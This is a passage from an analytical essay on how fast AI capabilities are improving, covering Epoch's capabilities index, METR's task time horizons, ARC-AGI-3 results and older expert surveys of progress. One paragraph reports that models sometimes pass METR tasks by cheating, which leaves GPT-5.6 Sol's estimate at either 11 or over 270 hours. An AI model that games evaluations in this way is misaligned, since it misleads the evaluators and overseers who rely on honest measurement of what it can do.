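Progress could also speed up gradually instead of bending at a single date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves. One was a straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, which could differ in both level and slope. A third could bend once, at a date chosen by the data. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

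Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted results they hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later models. It then added one more observation, refitted the curve, and repeated the process. The main criterion was the typical error over the next six months. Testing on later results guards against favoring a curve that fits past data closely only because it is flexible.

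Epoch did this for four measures of performance:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time;
- an index of mathematics, calculated from answers to individual questions in several tests;
- an index based on WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to write working machine-learning code for an unusual problem, without external tools.

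A single straight line underestimated progress on the first three measures. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across the three, showing a one-time jump and then progress two to three times as fast. On any one measure, though, several of the smoothly accelerating curves did about as well. The comparison is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that it shifted from one straight line to another.

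Frequent releases can make progress look faster by giving recent months more data points. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 held the record for about a year, but since Claude 3 Opus overtook it, the lead has changed 17 times and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks. Epoch therefore repeated its comparison using a value for every day, interpolated between records, and its main conclusions did not change.

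A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML. Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained their models for the benchmark's restricted conditions. Epoch's other measures depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. These fields are therefore well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct results. Companies were using it more heavily at the time. If this explains the difference, performance may have accelerated much less on tasks whose results are hard to check. But WeirdML is weak evidence for that, because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of rate could easily go unnoticed.

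### Reasoning models and the rest

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted the two lines again, this time only to models released since 2023. It found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The published scores make it easy to check these rates from the first and last record in each group:

| | Other models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| First record | GPT-4, March 2023: 126.2 | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 |
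| Last record | GPT-4.5, February 2025: 137.6 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 162.5 |
| Time between them | 1.96 years | 1.74 years |
| Gain per year, first to last record | 5.8 | 14.9 |
| Gain per year, Epoch's fitted line | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two lines overlap for about five months, so this compares two kinds of model more than two periods. Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the slower line can't continue beyond February 2025. Companies introduced long intermediate reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so comparing the lines doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

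When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the earlier, slower line at 132.6. The 4.7-point difference equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The line for reasoning models also rose 7.8 points a year faster, which added as much as the initial jump in about seven months. By September 2026 it stood at 165, while the earlier line would have reached 145 had it continued. That 20-point gap is as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

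Reasoning models improved at a nearly constant rate. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. There is good reason to call progress in this period alone linear.

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

Scores on some individual tests changed far more abruptly during the same period. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments that humans can all solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score when the test launched in March 2026 was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software the foundation uses to compare models on equal terms, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

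Astra's ECI score was close to the trend. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the score as 166, and Epoch's page for the model gives 167. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, fitted before Astra's release, predicted 165.3 for the release date, so Astra was only about three to six weeks ahead of the trend.

The sigmoid formula can reconcile the two results. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECI of 155, so the models that scored 0.5% and 62.7% are about 11 ECI points apart. A curve through both scores has a slope of 0.53 per point, much steeper than in the invented example above. Scores on such a test rise from 12% to 88% while capability rises by less than eight points, which takes about half a year at 14 points a year. Claude Opus 5 came between the two models, with an ECI of 161.6, and the curve predicts a score of 14% for it. The ARC Prize Foundation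 measured 30%, which corresponds to an ECI of 163.4. That is inside Epoch's interval for the model, so the curve is a rough but reasonable description.

A large jump on a steep benchmark is thus compatible with steady progress on the index. The size of the jump also depends on factors other than the model, such as the software around it. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when only the harness was changed, to one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. On the same curve, the increase from 62.7% to 99.9% would equal another 12 ECI points, or ten months of progress.

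The index has the opposite weakness. It averages over dozens of tests, so a new ability that shows up in only one of them hardly moves it. Astra's near-trend ECI is good evidence against a general leap, but it doesn't show that learning to solve unfamiliar environments was a small achievement.

### The records of late 2026

The next large record was above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The line fitted in September predicts about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. The new record is about five months ahead of the line and at the upper edge of what Epoch would have expected from the next record-setting model.

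The result could be an early arrival, a level shift or the start of a faster rate, and only later records can show which. The comparison is also inexact, because Epoch recalculates all scores as it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the September data and 162 in Lee's figures. Two older models changed places between the first break test's data and the September data, as Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3. Epoch has since adopted a new statistical model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty according to Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Revisions of about a point are too small to explain a gap of six, but they make it hard to tell whether the result lies inside the interval.

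Data from inside Anthropic suggest a larger acceleration. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, METR examined the scores of Anthropic's released and internal models on the company's own version of the ECI. The scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other companies' models lowered the ratio to 1.4.

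One possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up, in which case its models would improve faster than the field's best. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had run into the same problem with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos. Compared with the company's previous models, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two, but outside estimates of its score on Epoch's scale put it on the industry's trend. As a reader of Todd's essay pointed out, both results used the same scores from Anthropic and differed only in the models used for comparison. METR also allows that other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, in which case 1.4 would be too low.

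The choice of starting date also matters. Epoch's public scores show no acceleration between the periods before and after GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. But when the same records are divided at GPT-5 Pro, released in October, the rate rises from 12.8 to 18.2 points a year, or 1.4 times. GPT-5 Pro was about two points below the trend line, which lowers the rate before it and raises the rate after it. The public record up to June 2026 therefore can't confirm METR's larger estimate, but it doesn't disprove it either, since METR used internal models that Epoch hasn't scored.

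### Criticisms of the scale

The ECI's units depend on which S-shaped curve is chosen for σ. Suppose that a model scores 50% on a benchmark, its successor 88% and the next one 98%. On the logistic curve that Epoch uses, the second step is 95% as large as the first, so progress looks nearly steady. On the cumulative normal curve, which would be just as natural a choice, the second step is only 75% as large, which looks like a clear slowdown.

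This objection only slightly weakens the evidence for the break. The two curves differ mainly near 0% and 100% and are almost proportional between 20% and 80%. With enough overlapping benchmarks, most models have some scores in that middle range. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but, as with Elo and error rates, it can't produce a sudden doubling of the rate. The near-perfect linearity of the reasoning models is therefore less informative than the difference in slope between the two lines.

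A change in the tests is a more serious problem because it can distort the scale itself. If the harder benchmarks reward the long, step-by-step problem solving that reasoning models are trained for, those models will rise faster on the index than their general ability warrants. The acceleration would be real for those tasks but smaller for others. METR's task lengths and Epoch's mathematics index also combine easier and harder problem sets, so the three measures that sped up may share this flaw and shouldn't count as independent confirmations. A test that stays the same throughout avoids this. WeirdML comes closest to that among Epoch's four measures and shows no acceleration, but its record before reasoning models is too short to be conclusive. Recalculating the index with only benchmarks that existed before September 2024 would be a better check, though only for the period when those benchmarks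 still had room for improvement.

The choice of tests affects the comparison between leading models. By Lee's figures, Astra scores 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Astra's two scores differ by six points, which equals about five months of progress. Ho and colleagues found similar differences between companies. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images. Still, a single number predicts most results fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

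Ho and colleagues acknowledge two further weaknesses of their method. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles the weight of its questions, even though the models are the same. The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet, and scores on the flat lower end of an S-curve give little information about where the steep part begins. Capability estimates for the latest models depend most on these benchmarks, so the top of the scale is less certain than the range between the two fixed points at 130 and 150.

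Uncertainty about early scores matters most for the slower of Epoch's two lines. In the September data, Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 is 120.8 to 130.1. The models without long reasoning would have gained 8.6 points a year up to GPT-4.5 if GPT-4 were at the bottom of that range, and 3.9 if it were at the top. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, which implies 8 points a year, but it may have used the June 2023 version, which also scores 122 in Epoch's data. All of these rates are well below the faster line's 14 points a year. Errors in GPT-4's score alone could therefore reduce the acceleration from more than twofold to about 1.7-fold, but couldn't eliminate it.

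### No scores from before deep learning

Every model in Epoch's tests uses deep learning. The oldest record holder, Gopher, dates from December 2021, nine years after AlexNet. When Epoch tried to extend the index further back, it found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020. Extending it to the period before deep learning would require older programs that can take the same tests, but chess engines and programs that label photographs can't answer questions about mathematics or write code.

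Like the Atari scores, the ECI can't show whether the arrival of deep learning changed the rate of progress, because even its earliest rate includes whatever deep learning added. The 2024 change happened within deep learning, as companies began to train and use their networks differently. It shows that a steady trend in AI can change speed within months, which matters for forecasts.

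## The length of tasks AI systems can complete

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Hours of work have a meaning outside the metric, unlike points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR's series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, so, like the ECI, it can't show whether deep learning changed an earlier trend.

### How METR measures a time horizon

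METR pays specialists in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity to finish self-contained tasks as fast as they can. These specialists have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher usually estimates its length. A model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

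METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling choices, gives the curve that it fits to these results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped function used in the ECI, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans instead of estimating it from the models' scores. The curve also gives the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

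Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file. These horizons imply a β of about 0.6, so the curve predicts 81% success on one-hour tasks, 60% on six-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model can work alone. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so someone familiar with it might need much less time. The horizon isn't a sharp limit either. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

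### The series and its doubling times

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
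| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. The next three come from Metavert and include a correction that METR made in March. The original calculation had penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow and overstated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty shortened recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is a third of a doubling, so it has little effect on the growth rate over several years.

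If the horizon doubles every T days, then

log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/T,

which is a straight line when one plots the logarithm of the horizon against the date. In hours the same progress is exponential. A model with a one-hour horizon gives way to models with two, four and eight hours, and the gains themselves double. A change in the doubling time is a change of slope on the logarithmic plot.

METR's doubling times depend on where the line starts:

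| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not test the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the first row uses their old scores in both columns. On both sets of tasks, the doubling time gets shorter as the early models are dropped, whereas a constant slope would give about the same doubling time from all three starting dates. The periods must differ more than the table suggests, because the line from 2019 also includes all of the later, faster years.

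The 89-day figure overstates the sustained rate, though, because 2024 began in a lull. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon rose by only half a doubling in 14 months. It then rose twelvefold in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 80 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 113 days. A line that starts in 2024 therefore includes the recovery but leaves out most of the lull, much as the ECI's faster line does.

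In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found a smaller acceleration on the old tasks, estimating that the horizon's doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought companies might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 if they greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but GPT-5's horizon on those tasks was 2.3 hours. The change of tasks explains some of the difference from METR's later figures, since it shortened the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and lengthened GPT-5's by 55%.

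The doubling times are still more trustworthy than the horizon lengths. If METR overestimated every task's length by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results, treating the human completion times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The recalculations did not test the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger workers, whose times would make those tasks look too short. This error would grow as the horizons lengthened and would change the doubling time.

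### The sigmoid hypothesis

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania dispute that the growth is exponential at all. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the last of them from November 2025:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where d is the release date and γ is the level at which the horizon stops growing. Such a curve rises fastest, in minutes per month, at its inflection point and slows down afterwards. The fit put that point at June 6, 2025. On this view, the models since September 2024 lie on the nearly straight middle part of the curve, and a plateau may be close.

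Later models allow a direct test of Ge and colleagues' logistic curve. Such a curve is at half its final height at the inflection point. On the old tasks, which they used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the curve should level off between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already reached 4.8 hours on the old tasks, although the lower end of its interval was 1.8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the new tasks in the month the preprint came out. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new tasks than on the old ones, but raising the curve's limit by that much still leaves it under six hours.

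A linear trend in hours fits the data no better. The horizon rose by 79 minutes in the seven months from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, or 11 minutes a month. At that rate, the record in February 2026 would have been about 3.4 hours.

The S-curve seemed to fit so well partly because Ge and colleagues measured its errors in minutes. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had fitted its line to logarithms. An error of five minutes is small for a model with a two-hour horizon but enormous for GPT-4, whose horizon METR had measured at 5.4 minutes on the same tasks. An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025 that also passes near GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, yet this miss adds very little to an error measured in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they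 judged every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

Their second model is more interesting because it explains why a plateau might come. It splits a model's horizon into a base part and a reasoning part, which multiply:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)).

Base ability (b) and reasoning (r) both follow S-curves. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the model, that a product of several S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially as long as each new technology takes off before the previous one flattens. Growth stops when the last one flattens. They put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, then flattens unless a new breakthrough arrives.

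This forecast was also too low. A 196-day doubling time, starting from either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the old tasks, gives five to seven hours in early July 2026. The reasoning part can at most double after its inflection point, so the plateau should be roughly 10 to 13 hours, not counting any growth left in the base part. Claude Mythos Preview was above that by May, though METR considers its measurements unreliable in that range.

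Base ability does not seem to have flattened either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without intermediate reasoning. Its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, whereas the same researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons might pass seven minutes by 2028. The figure is rough because the test used different tasks and Astra came close to the limit of what they could measure, but it is still evidence against a plateau that began in 2024.

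It is harder to say whether growth slowed after July 2026, because METR's regular series has no later data point. In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update found some abilities still improving exponentially. The update's title also gives no sign of a plateau.

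METR objects to S-curves in general because their early part looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling of four hours, and an equally good reason not to treat the exponential trend so far as proof that no ceiling is near. Ge and colleagues wanted to establish only that a plateau was plausible, and they described continued exponential growth as plausible too. Their dates have proved wrong, but their argument that the trend may depend on new breakthroughs has not been refuted.

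Other critics object to loose use of the word "exponential". *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticizes charts by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, who drew exponential curves through percentage scores. One curve, with a doubling time of 237 days, implied that AI would beat human experts more than 100% of the time within weeks. The criticism is right about percentages, but it doesn't apply to task length, which has no maximum. The essay's other objection does apply to METR. Once a model gets better answers by working longer, a rising horizon may partly reflect more computing power spent on each task. On a set of puzzles, the leading model cost $8.08 per attempt, about twenty times as much as o3. Gains made this way would be real, but they would last only as long as someone was willing to pay for the extra computing power.

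### What changed in 2024

The dates of the faster growth don't quite match those of reasoning models, the obvious explanation for it. Analysts who fit two connected lines to METR's data tend to find the bend in March or April 2024, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, the first reasoning model, until that September. Epoch, using a similar method, found the bend in October. Some models without long reasoning, such as GPT-4o, also lie on the steeper line.

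The early date may come from the method. Suppose that reasoning models brought a jump of c doublings at time T and then d extra doublings per day. If the two lines have to meet, the second one must run back below the jump until it reaches the first, which happens at

t = T − c/d.

When the doubling time falls from 196 to 89 days, the growth rate rises by about 0.006 doublings per day. A jump of a single doubling in September 2024 would then move the bend in the trend 163 days earlier, to early April.

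GPT-4o's position on the faster line is weak evidence too. At the old rate, starting from GPT-4, the horizon would have been about 16 minutes by May 2024, but GPT-4o reached only five minutes. It was barely better than GPT-4, and it lies on the faster line because progress had fallen behind the old rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is stronger evidence. METR counts both its June and its October 2024 versions among the record-setting models, although neither used long reasoning, and the second came out after o1-preview. Companies may have been using reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they trained models to reason at length, which would fit both the dates and the kind of task that improved.

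A METR researcher's essay, *Straight lines on graphs*, doubts that reinforcement learning caused the bend and proposes three other reasons:

- Companies increasingly train models on tasks that a computer can check, and METR's tasks are of that kind, so the measured gains may cover a shrinking share of all work.
- METR's longest tasks may favour AI, for instance because a model can run the scoring program again and again while it works.
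- With only about 20 effective data points, the bend could be luck.

Luck becomes a less plausible explanation as new models arrive, a point conceded in the essay, and the results of 2026 have made it less plausible still. There is some evidence for the second reason. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because of research-engineering tasks in which the model improves a score step by step. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one of these tasks, which its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. But this result helps to explain a steep rise in early 2026, and other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, so it is weak evidence about 2024.

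The first reason is less a rival explanation to reinforcement learning than a limit on what it achieved. The essay accepts that progress on METR's kind of task sped up, and suggests that training on ordinary text improves everything while reinforcement learning speeds up progress further in the fields that companies choose. METR found similar growth rates in other domains, though at very different levels, but those domains also mostly had answers that are easy to score. Reinforcement learning, first without long reasoning and then with it, seems the most likely main cause of the acceleration on these tasks, but that leaves open how far the acceleration extends beyond them.

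### The longest tasks

In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already called the new task suite nearly saturated. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. On the curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6's results, predicted success falls by ten percentage points between 12-hour and 24-hour tasks. A ten-point error in the measured success rate therefore changes the estimated time horizon by a factor of two, and with only 31 long tasks, chance alone could easily produce an error that large.

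Because of how the curve is fitted, better results can shorten a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower. The length estimates for the longest tasks are probably also too high, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated its length. METR's rough correction for this shortens the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

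Because of these uncertainties, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but decided within two months that this was much too low.

Cheating can affect the estimates more than any of the statistical choices. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, so METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. The two figures are over four doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate. In September, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, focusing on whether the model would speed up AI research (results summarised in METR, 2026).

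The November update also included tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

Data from inside companies give another check on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If three and six hours are typical lengths for the two groups, METR's formula turns these rates into rough horizons:

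| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November, finds a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. It calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too long, and argues that real progress is much slower. The OpenAI data support this at the 80% level, but the 50% horizon in the same data doubled about every five months, faster than METR's long-run trend. OpenAI's agents improved faster at completing longer research tasks some of the time than at completing them reliably.

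## What researchers say about the pace in their own fields

Rating lists, benchmarks and time horizons cover only the fields where someone has tracked performance. Analogical reasoning and robotic grasping have no equivalent of the Swedish chess list. In such fields, the best available evidence about the long-run pace of progress is often what experienced researchers remember.

### Hanson's question

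Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012, after a conference on uncertainty in AI, he estimated in his post *AI Progress Estimate* that the probability-based methods he knew best had come 5 to 10% of the way from where they stood twenty years earlier to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked more researchers at conferences, workshops and private events for their estimates and added their answers to the post.

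| Year | Respondent | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and colleagues | Probability-based methods | 5–10% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
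| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | – |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, in the last 2–3 years only |
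| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster, in the last five years only |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | – |

Nine of the fourteen answers lie between 5 and 10%, which supports Hanson's typical figure. "No noticeable acceleration" fits the 2012 answers better than the full list, in which four respondents report a speed-up, three no change and two a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) states that only one respondent saw acceleration. That was true when the page was first published, but AI Impacts later added three more respondents who saw acceleration to the table without changing the summary.

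If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20/f years at the same rate. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) uses this to calculate the time remaining from 2020. For an answer given in year Y, it is

20/f − 20 − (2020 − Y).

An answer of 5% in 2012 gives 400 − 20 − 8 = 372 years, which is also the median for Hanson's sample. An answer of 10% gives 172 years. The two ends of the typical range are 200 years apart, although few people could distinguish 5% from 10% by memory. Hanson concluded only that there was probably at least a century to go, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts gives much the same range in its notes on his views.

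AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. If every field had to reach it, human-level AI would be about 4,000 years away, based on Husfeldt's answer. If one method can work in many fields at once, as pretrained networks did on language tests, the fields' separate rates of progress are a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

### The same method with other researchers

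In 2016 AI Impacts included Hanson's question in a much larger survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 responses, 21% of the researchers contacted. Only some respondents got Hanson's question. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they named the area they had worked in longest and said how long they had worked in it. They then estimated what fraction of the gap between the area's state when they started and human ability had since been closed.

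| Respondents | Number | Median time to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |

Length of experience explains much of the difference. The median respondent to the 2016 survey had worked for six years. Someone who reports 13% after six years of work implies a date 36 years away, while someone who reports 12% after twenty years implies a date 142 years away.

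AI Impacts suggests two reasons. Most of the progress may be recent, so that nearly as much of it happened in the last six years as in the last twenty, or newcomers may overestimate the progress they have seen. It is also possible that people tend to give a modest percentage whatever the period, in which case the method mostly measures how long they have been working.

Even the veterans in the 2016 survey, of whom there were only eight, gave answers that implied a much earlier date than those of Hanson's sample. The choice of fields probably contributed to the difference. Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because with hindsight one can always define a field that has made great progress. Respondents in 2016 named their own fields, and some named "deep learning". A survey of machine learning authors also leaves out fields such as knowledge representation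 and analogical reasoning, where Hanson's respondents had reported little progress.

Respondents who named machine learning as a whole implied 32 years, and those who named a narrower field implied 44. This is the wrong way round if human-level machine learning requires human-level performance in its parts. (The two groups have 69 and 70 members, more than the 107 usable answers, so they must overlap or the counts are wrong.)

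The overall median of 36 years is close to the median answer to a direct question in the same survey, which was a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 40 years of 2016. But the median was 90 years for a question about automating every occupation, which followed a series of questions about particular jobs. Because these two answers differ so much, agreement with one of them is only weak support for the 36-year figure.

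### Extending the rate to 100%

Both calculations assume that the average rate of the past will continue. Suppose instead that the second half of a period of T years brought r times as much progress as the first, and that the pace keeps changing by the same factor every T/2 years. If the field covered a fraction f in those T years, it reaches human level after a total of

(T/2) × ln(1 + (r² − 1)/f) / ln r years.

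The table applies this to a typical answer from Hanson's sample and to the six-year career used above, counting from the date of the answer.

| Second half compared with first | Years remaining after 5% in 20 years | Years remaining after 13% in 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | Never; progress stops at 26% | Never; progress stops at 68% |
| Same pace | 380 | 40 |
| 10% faster | 153 | 24 |
| 20% faster | 105 | 18 |
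| 50% faster | 60 | 11 |
| Twice as fast | 39 | 8 |

Hanson's respondents had to compare two decades from memory. They would probably have noticed if the pace had doubled, but not if it had changed by 10 or 20%. An answer of 5% with no noticeable acceleration is therefore compatible with reaching human-level ability in about a century, in four centuries or never. If a respondent did report acceleration, that is a reason not to use the constant-rate figure at all.

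The past rate also depended on exponential growth in computing power, which doubled about every two years before 2012. Another 380 years at that pace would mean 190 doublings, or a 10^57-fold increase. The Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms, so computing power must stop growing long before then. Either progress would slow down, or human-level ability takes far less computing power than the extrapolation implies. Human brains make the second more likely. If so, extrapolating from the respondents' percentages overestimates the time remaining. Hanson's extrapolation could still be about right if ideas limited progress in these fields more than computing power did, but then researchers would have to keep producing ideas at a constant rate for centuries.

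Researchers thought hardware mattered a great deal. AI Impacts asked them how much of the previous decade's progress would have been lost if the cost of computing had fallen only about half as far on a logarithmic scale, and the median answer was 50%. The median for halving the progress in algorithms was also 50%. If the two contributions simply add up, halving both should remove half of the progress, but the two medians add up to all of it. Either each input is worth much less without the other, or the answers are rough impressions.

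### A percentage without a scale

The percentage of the way a field has come to human ability depends on the scale used, and neither survey specified one. In the earlier example of an error rate that halves every two years, the rate falls from 32% to 16% in the first two years. If people make 1% errors, the program has covered 16 of the 31 percentage points between it and people, or 52%. On a log scale, it has covered one of the five halvings needed, or 20%. Extrapolating from 52% suggests the program will take about four years in total to match people, while extrapolating from 20% gives the correct answer of ten years.

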